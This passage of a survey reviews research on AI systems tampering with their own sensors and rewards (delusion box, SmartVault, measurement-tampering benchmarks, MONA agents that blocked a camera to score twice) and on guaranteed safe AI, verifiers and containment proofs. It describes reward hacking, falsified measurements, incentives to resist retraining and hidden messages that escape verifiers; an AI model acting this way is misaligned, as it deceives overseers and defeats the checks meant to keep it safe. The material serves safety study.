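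In all these cases, an error bound fails if the reading is wrong by more than ε, whatever the cause. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly says that the validity of a test of an AI model depends on whether the model's solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. The cause of a false reading still helps predict how often it will recur. Mud gets on the lens about as often as the robot crosses wet fields, but further training can make false readings more common if they increase the system's reward.

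### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what an idealized agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations. They placed a *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which runs the program on the observation that the world produces and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves observations unchanged.

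The agents weigh every computable world that fits their past observations, which no real computer could do, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Ring and Orseau compared four kinds:

- A *reward-maximizing* agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever.
- A *goal-seeking* agent succeeds when its observations match a goal, and earlier success counts for more. It programs the box to produce matching observations.
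- A *prediction-seeking* agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to produce a predictable sequence.
- A *knowledge-seeking* agent scores by ruling out possible worlds. Observations that it wrote itself teach it nothing about the world behind the box, so it doesn't keep using the box.

For the reward-maximizing agent, a short calculation shows when the box becomes attractive. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it would get without using it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step, since the reward is 1 if the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

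P > 1/(2 − r).

If honest work earns a reward of 0.5, the agent needs to be more than 67 percent sure of the box before it switches, and if honest work earns 0.9, more than 91 percent. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch, but only an agent that already gets full reward has no reason to switch.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less certainty to choose false observations, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If false observations can meet the goal in 2 steps and the real route takes 10, a 0.4 percent chance that they will work is enough.

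Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", not as theorems. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to suspect that the box exists, so the results don't show how a limited learner would discover it.

The utilities of the three agents that use the box are computed from observations, and so is a constraint on the estimated margin h(x̂). The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the problem, but its utility doesn't reward avoiding harm or delivering a parcel.

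The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents lose accurate information about the world when they overwrite their observations. The reward-maximizing agent can keep that information, because it can falsify the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact. Similarly, a robot that could falsify only its safety reading would remain competent at everything else.

### Incentives as paths in a graph

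In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a method for finding such incentives without building the agent. They draw a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and the other variables. An arrow means one variable can directly affect another, and an arrow into a decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

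A variable has an *instrumental control incentive* if the agent can influence its own utility through that variable. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) informally describes the test as whether the agent's choice would still matter if it influenced this variable independently of everything else the decision affects.

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use two rules for reading the graph. An agent can gain reward by influencing a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to the reward. If every path from the variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative.

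The rules give different answers for a constraint on the cart's estimated margin and one on its true margin. Suppose the cart's objective is its pay minus a penalty for breaking the constraint, with a penalty so large that breaking the constraint is never worthwhile. If the penalty depends on the estimated margin, it can be reached from the action in two ways:

- action → position → image → estimate → penalty
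- action → lens → image → estimate → penalty

The lower path reaches the penalty through the estimate without passing through the cart's position, so the system may have an incentive to change the lens just to change the reading.

If the penalty depends on the true margin, the paths are:

- action → position → penalty
- action → lens → image → estimate → later action → position → penalty

Every path from the lens now passes through one of the system's later actions, so the system can benefit from affecting the lens only by getting better information.

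To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose the cart receives a reward of 6 for unloading one metre before the line, or 10 for unloading half a metre past it. Smudging the lens reduces the reward by 1 and adds 0.8 metres to the reading.

| Plan | True margin (m) | Estimated margin (m) | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lens, unload before the line | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Smudged lens, unload before the line | 1.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
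| Clean lens, unload past the line | −0.5 | −0.5 | 10 |
| Smudged lens, unload past the line | −0.5 | 0.3 | 9 |

If the estimated margin must be at least zero, the best permitted plan is to smudge the lens and cross the line, for a reward of 9. The best plan changes to keeping the lens clean and stopping before the line if the same requirement applies to the true margin instead.

The incentive is formally defined by changing one variable at a time. For the plan that is best under the constraint on the estimate, changing only the reading to what a clean lens would give makes the estimated margin −0.5. This breaks the constraint, so there is an incentive to control the reading. Under the constraint on the true margin, changing only the reading makes no difference to the best plan.

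### Limits of constraining the true margin

In a simulator, a designer can penalize crossings of the real line. In operation, the true margin isn't available, but a planner with a world model can predict either what the camera will show after each plan or, starting from the present estimate, where the cart will be. For the last plan in the table, an accurate model would give a margin of +0.3 metres in the first case and −0.5 metres in the second.

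Bill Hibbard proposed the second approach for reward in 2012, in response to the delusion box. The agent's utility depends on the world as its model represents it, and the agent uses observations to keep the model accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This argument helps little with a safety proof, which has to rule out the simple failures too.

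Everitt and colleagues add that the program that assigns reward must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. They also find that an agent may have an incentive to protect its model from change, because a retrained model could make it pursue a different objective later. An agent that plans as if its current model will always govern its actions lacks this incentive, provided the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

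A barrier filter checks whether the current action lowers the safety margin too quickly. Touching a curtain while standing still doesn't lower the margin, so the filter allows the smudge, and every later check uses the false reading. The filter doesn't plan far enough ahead to choose an action for its effect on the sensor. The incentive to cause the smudge lies with the planner or trained policy that proposes the actions, because it can benefit several steps later.

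Separating the planner from the filter also weakens the result about the true margin. That result requires every path from the reading to pass through the planner's own actions, and the filter's decisions aren't among them. Suppose the filter subtracts ε = 0.8 metres, enough to cover the worst smudge, and a third unloading point, 0.4 metres before the line, is worth 8. With a clean lens, the reading is 0.4 and the filter blocks the plan. With a smudged lens, the reading is 1.2 and the filter allows the plan, which is then worth 7. A planner penalized only for truly crossing the line would prefer this to the 6 it can get with a clean lens.

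The margin keeps the cart on the safe side here. But the smudge has used up the filter's whole allowance for error, so an unrelated error of half a metre could now take the cart past the line. A worst-case margin prevents harm from tampering only if it covers every reading the system can produce, plus all other errors. No finite margin covers a delusion box, because the box can output any reading.

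Sharing a sensor can discourage tampering. If the cart steers with the same camera the filter uses, smudging the lens makes steering harder. Everitt and colleagues point out that this disincentive disappears when the agent and the reward function use different observations. Giving the filter its own camera protects it against ordinary faults in the other one, but also lets the planner smudge the filter's lens without making steering harder.

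### The guarded vault

In the cart example, an engineer could look at the lens. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, considers plans too complicated for anyone to check this way. Its imaginary SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the machinery, and people watch the room through a camera.

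The system's predictor takes the camera's recent images and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that the camera will record. People judge whether predicted videos look good, a second model learns to imitate these judgements, and a search finds actions whose predicted video gets a high rating from that model. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others might let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good.

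Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install more cameras, which would make it harder for the system to falsify what the sensors report. But they don't want to rely on the extra cameras, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might make all the cameras show a false scene at once. A person who visits the vault is another sensor, and in the worst case the system could incapacitate the visitor and write the visitor's report itself. Christiano and colleagues also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

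*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a model to truthfully report facts it already represents internally. Suppose a predictor forecasts what a camera pointed at a diamond will show, and a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor presumably has to represent the picture. The obvious method adds a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple cases in which they know the answer and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

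This method can fail even if the reporter answers every training question correctly. One reporter could translate the predictor's internal representation into an answer, while another could predict what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. Both give the right answers in simple cases, where people's conclusions are right. When the tampering is too subtle for people to detect, the second reporter reports that the diamond is there because a person would think so. Both reporters fit the training data, so which one results depends on which the training process favours.

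In the vault, the latent state may contain the missing fact, but nobody has a reliable way to extract it. This is a different problem from a hazard that the latent state doesn't record.

Whether the latent state contains this information depends partly on how the predictor was trained. Everitt and colleagues note that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent a fact only if some possible future observation would reveal that fact. If a fake diamond would look identical to the camera forever, a predictor could make perfect predictions without distinguishing the fake from the original, and no reporter could then elicit the difference. The proposal therefore suits tampering that some observation could later expose, such as placing a picture over the lens that might fall off.

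### Early tests of tampering detection

Two years later, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the vault example into an experiment. Their paper, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements to make it look as if a system has achieved an outcome that it hasn't. They built four sets of text examples, each with several measurements of one outcome. Every measurement is favourable in both a *real positive* and a *fake positive*, but the outcome is good only in the real positive.

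In the vault examples, short Python programs add, remove and replace objects in a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check the list's maximum shine, maximum hardness and printed contents. A program can remove the diamond, insert an equally hard rock, and rewrite the functions that report shine and contents. All three measurements then indicate that the diamond is still there, even though it is gone.

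The detectors could learn the true outcome only from simple examples without tampering. Roger and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 50 percent. They used a model trained directly on the true outcomes as an upper bound.

| Examples | Outcome | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | The diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Four new methods beat the simple baselines |
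| Stories about an AI company manager | The company really makes its target profit | Three checks by an auditor | Three new methods beat the baselines, all far below the ceiling |
| Edited texts | The original text meets a condition | Three properties of the edited text | Two new methods beat the baselines, both below the ceiling |
| Programming tasks | The function is correct | Five to ten test cases | The baselines did better than the new methods |

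No method reached the ceiling on any of the four sets. For the vault, the paper's text and summary table differ on how close the best methods came. In the stories, some simple detectors did worse than guessing, so what they had learned from the easy examples was misleading there.

The new methods failed on the programming tasks, which Roger and colleagues consider the closest to a problem that developers would soon face. The models also had trouble predicting the test results and the true outcomes on these tasks, so the methods may have failed because there was little knowledge to elicit, rather than because realistic tampering is harder to detect.

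These models were small by current standards, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and none had learned to tamper. The researchers constructed the false measurements themselves. The benchmarks therefore test whether a detector can tell false measurements from real ones. They do not show how often a trained system would produce false measurements, or whether further training would make them harder to detect.

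Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later got similarly mixed results on a related problem. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, they used the internal features of language models to flag cases that differed substantially from the training environment. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. They conclude that such methods may be useful in low-stakes settings but probably need to improve before anyone uses them in high-stakes ones.

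### From an incentive to behaviour

As Everitt and colleagues note, a path in a graph doesn't show that training will produce tampering. An arrow means that one variable can depend on another, but the dependence may be absent in a particular case. The graph can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally separates intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether an optimal policy would gain or lose from control over a variable. A trained system may be far from optimal, so it may never discover that the curtain smudges its lens.

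Some evidence suggests that tampering can be rare even where it is possible. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) reports that Denison and colleagues observed language models tampering with their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials built to test for it, or about 0.14 percent.

But in a small environment, ordinary training has produced the behaviour that the graph identifies as a risk. *MONA* (2025) trained agents in a grid world where the intended task was to push a single box into a hole while a camera watched. An agent could block the camera's view with another box and then score twice. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in MONA's original data, the agents exploited the blocked camera in 91.5 percent of cases and did the intended task in 7.7 percent.

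The same experiment supports the causal explanation. Blocking the camera brings reward only several steps later, and the MONA method trains the agent on immediate consequences, using an overseer's approval in place of later ones. With a perfect overseer, exploitation fell to zero and the agents did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time. The camera was as easy to block as before, but training no longer rewarded the later results of blocking it. In small pilot runs with an overseer learned from examples, Heath also observed no exploitation in the best run, but that agent did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. Most of its failures came from not learning the task, so the absence of exploitation is weak evidence of how safe such an overseer would be after full training.

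These agents acted on a four-by-four board and could block a camera by pushing a box, so they could discover how to do this through random exploration. A robot in a warehouse has many more possible actions, and few of them alter a sensor in a useful way. The grid world shows that an agent can learn to tamper by trial and error, without any general understanding of cameras, but it doesn't measure how often larger systems would learn to do so.

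The diagram is more useful to a designer when it shows that a path is missing. If the diagram is correct and no path to the objective runs through a false reading, the system gains nothing by tampering with the reading, however capable it becomes. But each missing arrow is an assumption about the physical machine, and an engineer who doesn't know about the curtain will leave out the arrow from the cart's action to the lens.

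## Guaranteed safe AI and the accuracy of its world model

An engineer who doesn't know about the curtain has a wrong model of the cart's surroundings, and a valid proof about that model may not hold for the cart. Some researchers want to use proofs of this kind to make very capable AI systems safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named the approach *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts:

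- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The system's outputs reach the world only if the verifier approves them, so the system can be a neural network that nobody understands. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car's other components, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. The specification would be a ranked set of rules for safe driving.

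The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, to over-approximate those effects. An over-approximation includes everything that can happen and possibly more. This requirement would make the proof apply to the world, as the condition φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) does for a latent safety filter.

### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it successfully:

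| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people wrote |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
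| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

The latent world models that robots learn from camera images are at Level 1. Level 5 suits properties that don't depend on the surroundings, such as a proof that a program never commands a motor voltage above a fixed limit, whatever input it receives. One system can combine levels, for example with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker model of the people around it.

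The cart illustrates the *sound abstraction* of Level 4. Divide its track into cells one metre long, and suppose it never moves faster than half a metre per second. A cart in the cell between 3 and 4 metres from the line will be in that cell or one of its two neighbours a second later, so the abstract model has to allow all three cells. If no path in the abstract model crosses the line, the real cart can't cross it. The model also allows the cart to move two cells in two seconds, which is impossible at that speed. The only error that extra paths like this can cause is to make a safe plan look unsafe.

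Dalrymple and colleagues see good reason to believe that current physics is completely accurate in some domains. They would verify a system against that physics and require that it never leave those domains. They expect the computation to be immensely complex and suggest building the model in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to guarantee safety. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells contain, which engineers have to infer from data because nobody can deduce it from physical law. An accurate model of human behaviour would also probably be too complex to interpret, so they propose specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check all of them. For example, a car's model could include every direction a pedestrian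 might walk, at any speed up to some limit, without predicting which way the pedestrian will go.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that many methods for learning models from data are confidently wrong in new situations. It proposes Bayesian inference, which spreads belief over many candidate models. Exact inference is usually infeasible, but approximations get better with more computation. More computation doesn't help, however, if none of the candidates describes the world correctly.

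They also give a simple formula for the effect of model error over time. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the formula gives about 90 percent. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so keeping the figure at 99 percent for one hour requires an ε below about 3 in ten million. The formula assumes that ε holds at each step, given that the model has been right at every earlier step. ε must also hold for the policy that actually runs, which may visit different states from the ones engineers used to estimate ε.

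A related 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro starts with hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the physical chips running the software. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, Tegmark and Omohundro want simple sensors, memory devices and processors that each come with a physics-based proof of compliance and a protocol that reveals failure or tampering. Engineers would combine these into larger systems and build each system's proof on the proofs for its parts. Early uses could include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. Proofs about such chips need a model of a device that people designed, which is far easier to get right than a model of a city or a human body.

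### Two sources of risk

The main objection to all these proposals concerns the accuracy of the world model. Let b be the proved bound on the probability of harm if the model is right, and let p be the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Harm can occur with a right model, which has a probability of at most b, or with a wrong one, which has a probability of at most p. Therefore

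total risk ≤ b + p.

If b is one in a billion and p is 1 percent, the bound on the total is 1.0000001 percent. A better proof that reduced b to one in a trillion would make no practical difference, while a better model that halved p would halve the bound.

How much the proof itself contributes depends on the risk that would exist without it, even if the model were right:

| Risk within the model, without a proof (%) | Bound on total risk, without a proof (%) | Bound on total risk, with b = 10⁻⁹ (%) |
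|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 |

A proof adds little if ordinary testing has already made a system reliable, as in the bottom row, but it can remove most of the risk if engineers have strong reasons to distrust the system. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI have untrusted systems in mind, so the objection is weaker against them than it would seem from the 1 percent figure alone.

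The bound is also pessimistic because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. If it leads to harm one time in ten, the total in the example is about 0.1 percent. But the bound covers only harms included in the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a world model should include uncertainty about itself. If the verifier works with a distribution over models and a plan is harmful in models that hold 1 percent of the probability, the proved bound can't be lower than 1 percent. This moves part of p into b, where an auditor can examine it. The approach doesn't cover errors shared by every model in the distribution.

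### What the critics say

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, makes the objection in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it as one of a varied set of safety methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it. In his view, guaranteed safe AI has only moved the problem "around a bit", because its advocates still have to convince people that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the effort on threat modelling, which means listing possible harms and asking directly why each would or wouldn't happen.

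His example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro about machines that synthesize DNA. He reads it as requiring proof that each sequence is safe for humans, and says such proofs would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Even with complete rules, a precise prediction would need initial conditions that nobody can measure in a living body. He therefore doubts that anyone could build a provably safe DNA synthesizer, since predicting whether a new virus is dangerous could require simulating a whole body at the molecular level.

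Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model has far too many parameters for verification tools to analyse, but the proposal does not involve verifying the parameters. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, largely agrees with him about the parameters and replies that the proofs concern the world model and the system's outputs. Omohundro, another co-author, describes a *gatekeeper* that requires the AI system to supply a proof with every solution. A short, trusted program can check the proof, even though finding it may be very hard.

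### Conservative models

Ammann's main reply to the fidelity objection is that a model can be reliable without being precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees or 49. It doesn't need complete initial conditions, as long as its limit holds for all the conditions that might be present.

She applies this idea to viruses. To show that a virus can't infect people, scientists would check whether any pairing of one of its proteins with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. This requires a model of a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, not of a whole body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

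Her example answers the claim that only a simulation of the whole body would be enough. But it depends on biologists having identified every relevant surface protein and every way into a cell, a claim about the world that no proof can establish. It also leaves out sequences that code for toxins, which can do harm without infecting anyone.

Omohundro instead says that he and Tegmark never intended the machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would have to prove only that it synthesizes nothing else. This proof is feasible because it concerns only string comparison and the security of a device. The board makes all the biological judgments, so p now includes the probability that it approved something dangerous. The change is still useful because it prevents an AI system from ordering a sequence that no person has approved.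 However, nobody can use the machine for a new sequence until the board has approved it.

Critics also doubt that conservative models can be sound and still permit anything useful. If a model allows for pedestrians stepping in any direction at any moment, a car may have to slow to walking pace on every busy street. Narrowing the set of behaviours lets the car drive normally but makes it more likely that someone will do something the model excludes. Engineers can choose how far to narrow the set, but they can't avoid the trade-off without learning more about pedestrians.

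Omohundro responds to Dickson's point about physics by saying that the known laws cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own tested models. Other participants in the debate reply that engineers rarely derive these models from fundamental laws, and instead fit them to measurements for one kind of application and add large safety factors for what the models leave out. This means that most engineering models are not the verified abstractions of Level 4. Their accuracy rests on experience with similar cases, though this doesn't show that they are unreliable.

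### Narrow domains and runtime checks

Ammann recommends the approach for domains that scientists understand well and that are neither chaotic nor dominated by the choices of individual people, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

Some physical systems already have models with proved error limits. *Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system from the early 2010s that controlled the cooling of a research data centre. It used about a hundred temperature sensors and a simplified model of air temperature built from measured data. An analytical bound determined when the controller could use a prediction. Ghosh argues that critical systems need a model that either predicts an action's consequences within a certified tolerance or reports that it can't. He notes that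 the older methods' bounds held only for seconds, and that engineers had to calibrate the constants separately for each building. He adds that operators avoid faults and extreme conditions, so there is little data from the states where a wrong prediction would matter most.

Restricting the approach to narrow domains is a good answer to the fidelity objection, but it reduces what advocates can promise. Critics complain that advocates cite narrow domains when asked whether the approach is feasible and the dangers of general AI when asked why it is important. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection, particularly if they secured software and infrastructure that a dangerous AI system might attack. She doesn't claim the approach would solve the whole problem of AI safety.

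Software is easier to model than biology, but programs also interact with systems outside themselves. Programmers can prove that a program reads only certain files or resists certain attacks. Proving that it won't harm any other system is much harder. A program might send ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and trigger a bug that nobody has discovered. A proof that rules this out would need a model of the server that includes the bug.

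Advocates also propose monitoring the system while it runs. If observations differ from the world model's predictions, a backup controller takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching the main controller off isn't always safe, for example in a moving car. Ammann describes a design in which engineers prove only that, over the next couple of steps, the main controller keeps the system in states from which the backup can recover. The world model then has to be accurate for the main controller only over that short period.

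Someone who trusts the proof completely still has a reason to install a monitor, contrary to some critics who say that monitoring would be pointless if people really believed the guarantee. In the two-term bound, the proof limits b, while a monitor reduces the harm from a wrong model. But a monitor can't detect an error that doesn't affect its observations, as with the hidden coordinate in Mootz and colleagues' construction. The backup controller also needs its own certificate, which depends on another model.

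### Whether threat modelling avoids the objection

A world model may be inaccurate, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this objection applies to every safety method, because every method relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model makes these beliefs explicit.

A team that does threat modelling by listing ten threats and dealing with each one still faces some probability that its list is incomplete or that it has misjudged a threat. That probability plays the same role as p. Testing has a similar weakness, because test conditions may differ from conditions in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT. Its developer tested it for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

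But the general reply doesn't address Hatfield-Dodds's argument, which is about how best to use effort. If p is 1 percent and ordinary testing has reduced the risk within the model to 0.1 percent, a month spent looking for missing threats is probably more useful than a month spent on a proof. For an untrusted system whose risk within the model is 20 percent, the proof is probably more useful. Threat modelling also has the advantage that people are unlikely to conclude from it that the risk is one in a billion.

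The two methods overlap more than the debate suggests. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, an AI system translates programs between programming languages, and the world model includes a threat model of what an attacker can and can't do. Somebody has to do the threat modelling before the verifier can start. The proof adds a check of every case the threat model allows, including combinations that no person would have thought to examine.

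Imperfect models can also be very useful. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4 percent per decade after engineers had a better theory. The theory never described any bridge exactly. But a capable AI system, unlike a bridge, might do something close to searching for conditions that its designers left out of the model.

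### When the system searches for plans

A more serious version of the fidelity objection is that p depends on what chooses the plans. This is because a system that searches for rewarding plans may favour plans for which the world model is wrong.

Whether this happens depends on what the 1 percent measures. If the model is wrong about 1 percent of the plans that the verifier would accept, a system that searches widely for the most profitable plan could choose one of the misjudged plans far more than 1 percent of the time. In the earlier example, a wider search raised the risk from 2 to 86 percent. But if 1 percent is the probability that the model is wrong about at least one plan the verifier would accept, there is a 99 percent chance that the system has no error to find. The risk from model error is then at most 1 percent, however capable the system is.

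The two-term bound therefore holds for a capable system only if p is the probability that at least one acceptable plan breaks the model. Testing a random sample of plans doesn't establish this, because the sample can easily miss a rare error. An over-approximation that holds for every plan would, and the definition of guaranteed safe AI requires one "if feasible".

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss optimization mainly in relation to the specification. They warn that Goodhart's law applies to proxies for harm, so a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system plans well. They also require that the specification can be fully satisfied, which removes the incentive to keep optimizing it. But a system that has satisfied its specification usually has another objective, such as profit or speed, and pursuing it can still lead the system to plans that the world model wrongly shows as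 safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This is reasonable, but that model may exist only inside the AI system. The verifier needs a model that people can inspect and trust, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that interpretability may sometimes conflict with accuracy. An AI system that predicts the world better than the verifier's model does is also best able to find plans for which its predictions differ from the model's.

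Advocates hope to narrow this gap by using AI to help write the models. Ammann suggests training narrow systems to propose parts of a model and generate counterexamples, while human experts audit the result. She also limits the approach to systems that aren't capable enough to discover new physical principles by reasoning alone. This rules out the most extreme case, in which a system exploits physics missing from its world model, but the model may still omit ordinary things, such as a curtain that smudges a lens.

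Ammann also suggests that the verifier could require a proof that a solution is correct and is the only correct one. The AI system can then only give that answer or decline, so it cannot choose a plan for some other reason. She proposes this mainly to stop a system from hiding messages in its answers, but it would also limit selection for errors in the world model.

Many practical problems have more than one good solution, so she would also accept a limit on the number of choices. Suppose the system may choose among N acceptable plans, and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong about each. The probability that the model is wrong about at least one of them is at most N in a million. This bound is 0.1 percent for a thousand plans, but for a million plans it is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. The restriction also works only if the system can't influence which problems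 people give it.

We don't know how often an AI system would find errors in a verified world model. The concern is reasonable because solvers in engineering design favoured designs with optimistic errors, but those solvers worked with learned constraints rather than audited over-approximations.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. These examples were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

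*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications. One Oxford project was to develop safety specifications and test problems for AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. The project's leader said that the lack of rigorous safeguards was the main obstacle to industrial use.

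The programme had also planned to fund a team to develop specialized AI for this kind of work. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* scheduled the project to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, but ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. He proposed a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a possible first demonstration.

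According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told *The Guardian* in January 2026 that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable probably wouldn't arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He considered controlling and mitigating the harms the next best option.

ARIA then moved its applications work towards cybersecurity and dropped a planned second funding round for physical systems, although existing projects continued. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to rapid progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

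In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved the £18 million intended for specialized AI to tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software, and is due to end in late 2027.

These reasons don't include a finding that accurate world models are impossible, so the change of course doesn't confirm the fidelity objection. It does move the work to software, where the objection is weakest because programmers can inspect an entire program, which nobody can do with a power grid and its customers. The revised thesis still includes energy, transport and medical devices among its later goals. For scientific models with uncertain causes, such as those of the climate or the economy, it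 suggests that proofs may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

The thesis also notes that as machines take over the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then audit carefully. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to show people hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

Results on physical systems are modest so far. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and begun working with industrial partners. Neither the thesis nor ARIA's account of the programme reports a physical system in operation under a quantitative guarantee. The strongest example in the thesis is older work by DARPA, the US military research agency, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.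 By August 2026, ARIA was reviewing applications for cybersecurity projects in quarterly batches and expected to fund a small number.

### Containment verification

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, May 2026) shows what a proof can achieve when the world model is very small. It verifies an *agentic framework*, the software that receives an AI model's requests and carries them out by reading files or running tools. The proof has to hold for every possible sequence of requests, so it doesn't depend on predicting the AI model.

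The theorem compares two descriptions of the framework. One is an abstract state machine, in which each request leads to an event and a new state. The other is a more detailed state machine that represents the framework's operation. The proof has two requirements:

- In the abstract machine, every event obeys the safety policy, whatever requests arrive.
- Every step of the detailed machine matches a step of the abstract machine with the same request and a corresponding event, and a safe abstract step implies a safe detailed step.

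If the two machines start in matching states, their states still match after each step. Any run of the detailed machine therefore corresponds to a run of the abstract machine with the same requests. Every event in the abstract run is safe, so every event in the detailed run is safe.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework. The policy let it read only files in a chosen folder, run only approved tools and take at most a fixed number of steps. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and the proof checker Dafny verified each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

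This approach handles the problem of selection well. Even a very capable AI model can't find a sequence of requests that makes the state machine break the policy, because the proof covers all sequences. The result doesn't depend on the model's training or intentions. But the policy covers only what the framework does, not what the content means. A rule that lets an agent send email only to approved addresses doesn't stop it from sending lies to those addresses. If one of the approved tools can run any command, the guarantee is almost worthless.

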